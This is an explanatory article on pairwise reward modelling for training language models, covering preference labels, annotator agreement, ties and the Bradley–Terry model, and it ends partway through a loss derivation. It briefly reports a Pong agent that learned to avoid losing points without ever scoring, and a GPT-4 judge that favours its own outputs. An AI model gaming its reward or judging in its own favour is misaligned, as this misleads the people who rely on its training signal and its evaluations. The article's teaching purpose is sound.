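# Pairwise Reward Modelling: Predicting Which of Two Responses Is Preferred

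## The comparison task and its place in training language models

Pairwise reward modelling is the task of predicting which of two responses to the same request people would prefer. Engineers call a model that does this a reward model, because its judgements can serve as the reward when training another model. The technique became widely known with ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained partly on human comparisons and released in late 2022. It suits cases where most people can tell a better answer from a worse one but nobody can write a formula for a good answer.

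### Language models and the need for a judge

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Drawing one token after another produces new text. The text a user supplies is called the prompt, and the text the model produces is called the response or, in many papers, the completion.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token on a large amount of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model at this early stage, completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, but then went on to text about a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu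 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of the presidency, then stopped.

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower body of examples or towards a different goal. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that it is needed because the first stage of training teaches a model to predict the next token of a web page, which is a different aim from doing what a user asks. Models can also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which is usually called chain-of-thought. This began as a prompting technique ("Let's think step-by-step"), and developers now train models to do it, including models used as judges.

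Fine-tuning towards better responses requires a way to tell which responses are better. In mathematics and programming, a simple checker can often do this by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that such checkers depend on a reference answer or a specification, which many domains lack. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give the example of a message to comfort a friend who has lost his job. No answer key could cover every good message, and two good ones might have almost no words in common.

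People can judge such messages, but too slowly and expensively for training. So a model has to learn their judgement from a limited number of examples and then judge messages in their place.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its parameters so that actions with high rewards become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this idea up to modern neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. They observed that a reward for scrambling an egg is hard to write as a function of a robot's sensors. In their method, a person instead watches two video clips, each a second or two long, and chooses the better one.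 With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function.

For language models, the procedure has three steps. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model then learns to predict their choices. Finally, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert describes a penalty at this last step for moving too far from the starting model, which makes sense because the reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments.

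To build InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model on about 13,000 prompts paired with good answers written by labellers. For the reward model, they collected labellers' rankings of outputs on 33,000 prompts. According to Lambert, each ranking covered four to nine outputs, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The reinforcement learning step used 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels.

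The labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In a preliminary check, labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had not merely picked up the tastes of the labellers who trained it.

The steps can repeat, with new comparisons of the improved policy's responses. Christiano and colleagues found that when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the aim. On Pong, the resulting player sometimes avoided losing points but never scored any, which led to very long rallies.

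### The task stated exactly

The pairwise task covers only the middle step of this procedure. Suppose a user asks, "How do I get red wine out of a white cotton shirt?", and a language model produces three responses.

- **Response A:** "Blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and soak the shirt in oxygen bleach before washing. Keep it out of the dryer until the stain has gone, because heat sets it."
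- **Response B:** "Just wash it. It should come out."
- **Response C:** "Great question! Red wine is no match for heat. Put the shirt in a hot dryer for an hour while the stain is still wet. The heat breaks down the colour completely, and your shirt will come out soft, fresh and perfectly white."

Response A gives a workable method and a useful warning. Response B is harmless but nearly useless. Response C sounds the most confident, but its advice would set the stain in the cloth. An annotator comparing A and B prefers A. This choice is the preference label, which makes A the chosen response and B the rejected one. The prompt, the two responses and the label form a preference pair.

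Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, treat a dataset as a collection of $N$ such pairs, each of them a tuple

$$(x,\; y_a,\; y_b,\; l) \quad \text{with} \quad l \in \{a, b\}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_a$ and $y_b$ are two different responses to it, and $l$ is the label. A reward model $r_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, receives $x$, $y_a$ and $y_b$ and generates a text $j$. Somewhere in that text, normally at the end, stands its verdict $\hat{l}$. Training aims to make verdict and label agree as often as possible:

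$$\max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}\big(\hat{l}_i = l_i\big).$$

Each term of the sum is the probability, over the randomness in the model's output, that its verdict on pair $i$ matches that pair's label. Dividing by $N$ gives the average over the dataset. Random guessing scores one half. The text $j$ may include pages of reasoning, but the formula depends only on the verdict.

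The letters in the tuple refer to positions. If response A is preferred to response B, the label is $a$ when A comes first and $b$ when A comes second.

Other recent work uses nearly the same definition. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, repeat the tuple unchanged, and Wang and colleagues change only the letters. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) adds an image to each tuple, for models that handle both images and text. A second convention always puts the preferred response first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, stores each pair as $(x, y^+, y^-)$. The information is the same, but anyone who shows both responses to a model must shuffle them, or the model can tell from their order which one is preferred.

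*RM-OPD* (2026) prints the full instruction given to its judge. The prompt asks the model to act as an impartial judge and includes the conversation and the two responses, under the headings "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", but not the label. The model must compare the responses briefly on whatever criteria matter for that question, such as correctness, safety or clarity, and finish with one letter. For the wine stain, a sound judgement might be that A explains what to do and warns about the dryer while B gives no method, followed by the letter A.

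### Data, input and output

The word "pairwise" can describe a model's training data, its input, or its output. Papers often don't distinguish between these, although a developer can choose each separately.

*Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on judging images, distinguishes two kinds of model by their input, and its definitions also apply to text. A pairwise model evaluates two candidates jointly and predicts which is better, while a pointwise model scores each candidate independently. A pointwise model can still perform the pairwise task if its scores are compared. For example, if it scores response A at 2.1 and response B at −0.4, the implied verdict is A.

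A reward model can learn from paired data without taking pairs as input. The standard reward model in RLHF takes one response and outputs one number, but it is trained on pairs, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. *J1* (2025) describes both a pairwise judge and a pointwise judge, and the pointwise one learns only from labels on pairs. *IRPM* (2026) likewise uses chosen and rejected responses to train a model that takes a single response, writes a critique of it and then gives it a score.

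The output may be a bare number, a label such as "A", or written reasoning followed by a label or score. A bare number is convenient and takes little compute to produce, but Chen and colleagues object that it comes without any explanation of how the model reached it. *RightDiff* (2026) describes the field as having recently moved from scalar scores towards models that generate critiques or rationales before they predict a preference. These newer models are called generative reward models. A general-purpose language model can do the same job without special training if it is given suitable instructions, and this practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge".

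| Model | Learns from | Reads | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's reward model, from Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings, split into pairs | One response | A number |
| Generative model in *RRC* | Pairs | Two responses | A label token |
| RM-R1, from Chen and colleagues | Pairs | Two responses | Reasoning, then a label |
| Pointwise-J1, from *J1* | Pairs | One response | Reasoning, then a score |
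| *IRPM* | Pairs | One response | A critique, then a score |
| MT-Bench judge, as Lambert reproduces it | No judging data, only instructions | Two responses | A short explanation, then A, B or a tie |

Terminology varies between papers. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) sorts models by "reward formulation", which is roughly the output, and by "scoring scheme". *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar grid but defines "pointwise" more broadly. Its model, DeepSeek-GRM, can read several responses at once, but the paper calls it pointwise because it gives each response its own score, by default a whole number from 1 to 10. In the narrower and more common sense, a pointwise model scores each response without seeing the competing one. The difference matters in practice because a response's score can change depending on which other responses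 the model reads with it.

The form of a reward model's output matters even when the training data stay the same. *RRC* (2026) compares two reward models built on LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and trained on the same preference labels. One outputs a number, and the other, a generative model, writes its verdict as text. The generative model was significantly better at ranking responses, but when the probability of its label token served as the reward in reinforcement learning, the gain was only marginal. An experiment with one small base model is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that ranks responses more accurately will also provide a more useful reward.

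### Why people compare, and what a comparison leaves out

Annotators could instead give each response a mark out of five. Lambert sets out such a scale but notes that common practice is to train on relative rankings. Marks can differ even when annotators agree on which response is better. In the wine example, one person might give response A a four and another a five, though both would put it above B.

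Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. They also tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons than from scores. Predicting comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely, but neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. The test used signals generated from each task's true reward instead of human judgments, so its results bear on how networks learn but can't settle how consistent people are.

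Comparisons have two further advantages. A person can often recognise the better of two answers without being able to write a good one. Comparisons also fit naturally into existing probability models of choice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes.

A comparison leaves out a good deal of information, including whether either response is any good. When B is compared with C, B wins and enters the dataset as "chosen", just as A does in the other pair. Lambert stresses that a chosen answer need not be correct, and that every response offered may be wrong. Scalar scores have the same limitation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding any constant to the scores of all responses to a given prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Scores of 3 for an answer to the laundry question and 1 for an answer to a question about tax therefore do not, by themselves, show that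 the laundry answer is better.

The label also doesn't record how strongly one response is preferred. A beats C by a much wider margin than B does, because B merely fails to help, but both pairs get the same kind of label. Some annotation schemes record the strength of the preference, for instance on an eight-point scale from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, but developers usually reduce this to a plain choice before training.

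The label also omits the annotator's reasons. Response A has a method and a warning that B lacks, and it is several times as long. A model cannot learn from this pair alone which of these differences led the annotator to prefer A. A label preferring A to C would help, because C is even longer, so a preference for length could not explain it. But length and quality may remain confounded across a whole dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeller may favour a long response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer.

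Finally, a label alone does not show whose preference it was. Ouyang and colleagues, who hired about 40 contractors, state that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

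## Where preference labels come from and what they record

A preference label can come from a person, another language model or a program that checks answers. Labels from all three have the same format and don't show their source. But they record different things, and a reward model can learn to predict only what its labels record.

### Choices made by people

The most direct judge of a response is the person who asked the question. Lambert shows an example in which ChatGPT gave a user two responses and asked them to choose one. The user's choice records their own taste, including wishes they left out of the prompt. Most published datasets instead use hired annotators, who judge answers to other people's questions. Ouyang and colleagues point out that annotators who have only the prompt may misread what its writer wanted. Annotators also follow instructions, so their labels record how they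 interpreted those instructions as much as what they personally prefer.

In early work, Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors one or two sentences of instructions for each task. The contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and could pick either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed during training that 10% of the answers were random.

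In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model whose summaries of Reddit posts would be as good as possible in the researchers' own judgement. They hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. During paid training, labellers saw which summary the researchers had picked for some pairs, and why. For each later pair, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the post, which brought out ambiguities. The labeller then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Each label is best understood as a guess at what the researchers would have chosen. The researchers took this care because labellers in an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had favoured summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

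The rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT were a faster way to obtain pairs. A ranking of $K$ responses contains

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, because each of the $K$ responses meets $K-1$ others and this count includes every pair twice. Ranking the three wine-stain responses A, B, C from best to worst therefore gives three preference pairs: A over B, A over C and B over C. Such pairs are not independent pieces of evidence, since they share responses and come from one person at one sitting. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training pairs at the expense of new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training batch.

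Two datasets from NVIDIA record more than which response was preferred. For the first, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators judged each pair independently. Each annotator either rated one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other or declared neither valid, and also wrote a justification. The dataset stores the ratings as whole numbers from −3 to 3, excluding 0. The guidelines rank following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They allow "slightly better" only when the responses are equal in correctness and in following instructions, and call for "much better" when one answer is correct and the other incorrect.

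The second dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has 40,476 samples, over four times as many as the first. The researchers recruited more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. They required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for tasks in other languages. Annotators could search the web but could not use language models, and they justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. The instructions varied by subject. Annotators judging code had to consider whether it contained enough comments and followed established style, so their labels partly record how readable the code is.

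### One pair under two instructions

Different instructions can reverse a preference label. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, response A to the wine-stain question still wins easily over response B. Suppose instead that a company that makes smart speakers tells its annotators to prefer whichever harmless response takes less time to read aloud. B would then win because it is only seven words long. Both labels are correct under their instructions, but a reward model trained on a mixture of the two would receive contradictory labels for the same pair of responses.

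While collecting training labels for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first. In their final evaluations, they told labellers that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. If a user asks for something dangerous, a response that complies could beat a refusal under the first instruction and lose to it under the second. They trained the reward model on the first kind of label, although they wrote that they really cared about the second set of priorities.

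### Choices made by a model or a checker

Lambert puts the cost of a serious effort to collect human labels at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and notes that many new projects use labels from language models instead. For UltraFeedback, a well-known dataset from 2023, GPT-4 scored four responses to each of 64,000 prompts for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe how other developers later turned these scores into pairs by averaging each response's scores and matching the best response with one of the other three at random. The preference in each pair therefore comes from the averaged scores, not from a direct comparison of the two responses.

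Rating responses separately can fail to record a preference between them. In HelpSteer2, human annotators rated each response on its own and also compared responses in pairs. When two responses received the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5% of cases.

A label from a model records that model's judgement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 agreed with only 86.0% of the labels on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and that it tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels learns these errors. Newer judges are more accurate, but researchers still have to check their labels against some other standard before treating them as evidence of what people prefer.

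Some prompts allow a simpler method. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a developer can generate several responses, check the final answers, and pair a correct response (chosen) with an incorrect one (rejected). Lambert also describes pairs built from explicit constraints. For example, a model writes two poems about a goldfish, one with the instruction to start each sentence with the letter g and one without it. The dataset stores both poems under the prompt that contains the instruction and marks the poem that follows it as chosen. *J1* also trains its judge partly on synthetic pairs.

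These labels record only whether a response is correct or follows a rule. A muddled solution that reaches the right number is labelled as preferred to a clear one with a slip in the last line. If the checker looks only at the final answer, it also accepts faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right place. When every response to a prompt is right, the method produces no pair, even if one explanation is far better than the others.

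### Ties and the strength of a preference

Annotators often find two responses about equally good. The treatment of such pairs affects what a reward model learns. Let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns to A being preferred to B, and let $q$ be the target stored in the data. The usual training loss for the pair is

$$-\,q \log p \;-\; (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. A plain label for A sets $q = 1$, so the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of A.

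When a person judged two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues gave each clip half the weight ($q = \tfrac{1}{2}$), so the loss is lowest when both clips have the same score. They left out pairs that people had marked as incomparable. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties in their rankings but dropped them before training, so their reward model was never directly trained to give equally good responses equal scores.

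Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead removed the option of a tie, because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. If annotators guess when they see none, about half of these labels will point each way. Averaged over many such pairs, the target is the same as with half weights, but noisier. However, the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter response when everything else was equal, and a rule like that can teach the model to systematically favour shorter responses.

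The researchers still ended up with ties when they combined the votes. For each pair, they kept the three most similar scores, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. Votes of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average to −0.33, which rounds to zero even though two of the three annotators agreed. Zeros made up 22% of the samples, and the researchers excluded them as too uncertain.

The strength of a preference can enter the loss too. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the function that turns a score difference into a probability. With a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared three losses:

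$$-\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad -m\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

The plain loss does not use preference strength. The margin loss subtracts $m$ from the gap, so a "much better" pair, with $m = 3$, needs a gap three points wider to match the plain loss. The scaled loss multiplies the plain loss by $m$, which has the same effect as showing the pair $m$ times. The size of the loss's slope determines how strongly training widens the gap. If a model scores the preferred response in a "much better" pair two points higher, that size is 0.12 under the plain loss, 0.36 under the scaled loss and 0.73 under the margin loss.

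On RewardBench, the plain and margin losses both reached 91.5%, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. Starting from a model already trained on helpfulness ratings raised these figures to 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7% respectively. The scaled loss scored highest both times, but the differences are small and come from a single base model and benchmark.

Strength of preference is also harder to standardise than direction. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators at the contractor Scale AI mostly rated one response "better" than the other, while the ratings from Translated, another contractor, clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, or that Translated's prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. If the first explanation is right, the margins used in a margin loss would partly reflect how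 annotators were trained, not just how much the responses differed.

### How often annotators agree

Other projects have also measured how often two people choose the same response. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, and *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) had two annotators judge the same chatbot outputs. The projects differ in design and in how much agreement guessing would produce.

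| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Best of four texts | About 60% among the researchers; 38% (sentiment task) and 46% (summaries) between researchers and labellers |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries, leaving out undecided answers | 72% among labellers; 73% among researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Responses to varied prompts | 72.6% among training labellers; 77.3% among a separate group |
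| *Peering Through Preferences* | 500 pairs, with "equal" allowed | 62.7% between people; 60.5% between people and GPT-3.5 |
| *How Far Can Camels Go?* | 119 pairs, with half a point if only one annotator chose a tie | 72% |

Random guessing would give 25% agreement in the first row and 50% in the second, so 60% agreement among researchers choosing from four texts is well above chance.

The HelpSteer datasets report Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Their version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels and 0.878 after filtering, and HelpSteer3-Preference reached 0.890 after similar filtering. The filtered figures are partly circular, because filtering removed the annotations and pairs with the most disagreement, so the raw figure is a better guide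 to how far people agree on the task.

Some disagreement comes from oversight. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement among researchers rose to about 95% on pairs they had discussed, although people who discuss a choice may also persuade one another. Agreement between labellers and researchers varied with the labeller's skill and the pair's difficulty, from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest.

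Disagreement limits the accuracy that a reward model can reach, though the limit is not the agreement rate itself. Suppose that a share $s$ of annotators would pick the more popular response in a pair, and that the test label comes from one annotator chosen at random. The best possible model always predicts the popular choice and is right with probability $s$. Two random annotators agree with probability

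$$s^2 + (1-s)^2.$$

If $s$ were the same for every pair, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would imply $s \approx 0.84$, which gives an accuracy ceiling of about 84%. If instead some pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses, the ceiling would be 72.6%. Real data probably fall between these extremes. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had trained them 72.4% of the time, about as well as another labeller would. Under these assumptions, 95% accuracy on such labels would be a reason to suspect a leak in the test data.

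When Stiennon and colleagues used the most common choice of three labellers instead of a single label, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still collected mostly one label per pair so that they could label more pairs with the same effort. They also found that discarding low-confidence labels made their reward model worse, which suggests that an unreliable label can still be better than none.

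### When disagreement is stable

The ceiling calculation treats disagreement as noise around a popular choice, but people may differ in lasting ways that a single label per pair hides. Suppose 60% of labels favour response A, which is detailed, over response B, which is short. Every annotator might be torn and pick A six times out of ten, or 60% of annotators might always want the detailed answer while the other 40%, who read on their phones, always want the short one. With one label per pair and no record of who gave it, the two datasets look the same. A policy trained to maximise the reward will tend to give everyone A, which in the second case disappoints the same people every time.

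*Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research showing that disagreement between annotators can reflect ambiguous wording or conflicting values as well as error, and that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. Pooling individual preferences can also produce a cycle, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. This figure is weaker evidence of stable differences between the groups than it seems, because chance alone could produce a similar one. If every annotator, expert or not, independently picked the more popular response 80% of the time, then, ignoring ties, the groups would choose opposite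 winners on about 11% of such pairs.

Jha's test of three language models as judges points more towards a systematic difference, because all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha first attributed this to noisier expert labels, then withdrew the explanation because the most consistent judges showed the smallest gap. The cause is still unknown. In the InstructGPT work, Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose choices had not been used in training, and accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6%. The models had therefore learned a little that was particular to their own labellers. However, all of these labellers followed the same instructions, and a more varied population might differ more.

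One option is to collect several votes per pair and keep them all. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns the votes into a soft label, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. With three votes for A, one for B and one tie, A receives 3.5 of 5 votes, so the target is $q = 0.7$ instead of 1. This preserves information that the HelpSteer filters discard, but it does not show whether individual annotators were torn or the group was divided, since both can produce the same share. Distinguishing them requires recording who cast each vote, as Jha recommends, and having the same people judge many pairs.

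With such records, developers can train a separate reward model for each user or group. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, fit one to each user's comparisons and describe other methods that share data between similar users, so that each person needs to label fewer pairs. They also point out that a reward model can predict a user's choices accurately and still be hard to train a policy on, which leaves that user with a poor policy. Their method starts from policies already trained for other users, and it improved average satisfaction by a factor of 1.2 to 2.1 over the strongest alternative. But the experiments used simulated robots and scripted users, so they provide little evidence about language models and real people.

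An easier solution is to record the standard behind each label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when pairs with opposite preferences were mixed together, reward models tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format. Specifying the preference for each pair in advance helped avoid these conflicts. In the wine stain example, the note "for reading aloud" would explain why B won.

These methods, including more raters and personal reward models, do not help if the annotator had no preference to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is worded, to answers that reflect no preference. Showing an annotator the same pair twice, some time apart and with the responses in reverse order, would at least reveal which choices stay the same.

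## Scoring each response separately with the Bradley–Terry model

A preference label shows which of two responses people preferred, but the standard reward model in RLHF scores each response separately. Psychologists and statisticians developed the formula that connects these scores to the labels before electronic computers existed. They used it to quantify things that can't be measured directly, such as taste or the quality of handwriting.

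### Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and Luce

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two specimens several times does not always choose the same one. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value. The person prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at the time. The more impressive specimen A usually is than specimen B, the less often the fluctuations reverse their order, so the share of judgements that favour A shows how far apart the two are.

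Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the positions of the specimens on the scale, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ the standard deviations of their impressions, and $\rho$ the correlation between the fluctuations. Thurstone's law is

$$S_A - S_B = z_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B},$$

where $z_{AB}$ is the point on a standard normal curve that has the observed share of judgements below it. The full law has too many unknowns to solve, so Thurstone described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, the fluctuations are uncorrelated and all have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. The square root is then $\sqrt{2}$. If 69% of judgements favour A, $z_{AB}$ is about 0.50 and the specimens are 0.70 units apart.

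Thurstone's law first applied to one person judging many times. He thought the law could safely be extended to a group in which each person judges once, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Annotators with lasting differences in taste do not meet this condition.

In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used for chess in the 1920s. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$, and

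$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 give the same prediction.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, applies the formula to a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters compared five of the six possible pairs, between 54 and 140 times each, but never compared version 3 with version 4. The fitted strengths of versions 1 to 4 were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. They imply that version 1 should win about 24 of its 140 comparisons with version 2, and it won 28. A statistical test gave no reason to doubt the model. The strengths also imply that version 3 should beat version 4 about 62% of the time, even though tasters never compared the two. Reward models depend on the same kind of inference, because they have to rank responses that no annotator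 has compared.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from his choice axiom, under which removing some options from a set leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) sets out the argument. Suppose that annotators who see all three wine-stain responses choose A 61% of the time, B 28% and C 11%. If C is removed, A's share becomes $61/(61+28)$, or about 69%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula for A against B, with their original shares as strengths.

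The axiom can fail if, for example, the third option is a lightly reworded copy of A. The people who like A would then split between the two versions, and A's lead over B would shrink. Annotators who see only two responses at a time never face that situation, but the axiom still constrains their choices. In the example, the odds are about 2.2 to 1 for A over B and 2.5 to 1 for B over C, so the odds for A over C must be the product, about 5.5 to 1. Real preferences may not follow this rule. They can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

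### From strengths to a sigmoid

Positive strengths are awkward for a neural network, whose output can be any number. The usual solution is to write each strength as an exponential, $\pi_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ may be negative. For responses A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

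where $A \succ B$ means that A is preferred to B and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The derivation is short, but the result depends on several assumptions:

- Each response to a prompt has a single fixed score, which combines correctness, tone, length and everything else that affects the choice.
- The probability of a preference depends only on the difference between the two scores.
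- The same S-shaped curve applies to every pair. A lead of 0.8 means 69% whether the question is about laundry or tax law.
- Once the scores are known, one judgement carries no information about the next.
- Every comparison has a winner.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one way annotators could satisfy these assumptions. Every response has a true quality. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the quality of each response and chooses the response with the higher total. Each annotator's choice is therefore deterministic, and the probabilities come from drawing annotators at random from a population in which the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal.

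If that difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's Case V. The choice matters little in practice because the two curves almost coincide. Bradley cites a comparison of typewriter carbon papers in which the two models gave very similar results.

The assumption of a single score is more doubtful. Bradley describes an experiment in which two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. Pork from the first diet won one of its ten comparisons with one judge and seven of ten with the other. Pooling the judges' choices hid this disagreement. Bradley's pooled strengths were 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, and a test detected no difference between the diets.

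Bradley reports that the Bradley–Terry model usually fits data from food technology and consumer testing. When it does not, one or more items often have a characteristic that the others lack, and this characteristic influences the choice whenever such an item appears. Versions of one food product mostly differ in degree, but one response from a language model may contain a warning, a joke or a refusal that the other lacks. The Bradley–Terry model's good fit to food data is therefore only limited support for using it on text.

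### A language model that outputs one number

The classical Bradley–Terry model estimates a separate score for every item, which requires many comparisons per item. This works for ranking language models. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of anonymous models. It had collected over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model.

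In preference datasets for training, by contrast, each response usually appears in only one pair, so $N$ responses come with just $N/2$ comparisons. The theoretical minimum for estimating $N$ separate scores reliably is on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. With only one label per pair, raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's would always fit the label slightly better, so the scores would drift towards plus and minus infinity. Estimating separate scores would also provide no way to score a response that is not in the dataset.

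The solution is to compute the score from the response itself. Statisticians in the 1970s scored sports teams and products in a similar way, using a weighted sum of measured features. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network $r_\theta(x, y)$, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The network uses the same parameters $\theta$ for every response, so a label on one pair also affects the scores of similar responses.

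Christiano and colleagues used this approach in 2017 for video clips of robots and games. Their network scored each moment of a clip, and they added up the scores for each of the two clips and put the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. According to Sun and colleagues, Christiano's team justified the formula as a special case of a choice rule due to Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already write summaries and added a layer that outputs a single score for a summary. Ouyang and colleagues did much the same for InstructGPT, replacing the layer that produces token probabilities with one that produces a score.

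Lambert describes the design that has since become standard. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden state at the last token can draw on the whole prompt and response, so the reward model uses that one. An added linear layer multiplies it by a vector of weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$r_\theta(x, y) = w^\top h_\theta(x, y) + b.$$

During training, the same network processes the prompt with the chosen response $y_c$ and, separately, the prompt with the rejected response $y_r$. Neither score depends on the other response. The two scores meet only in the loss,

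$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big),$$

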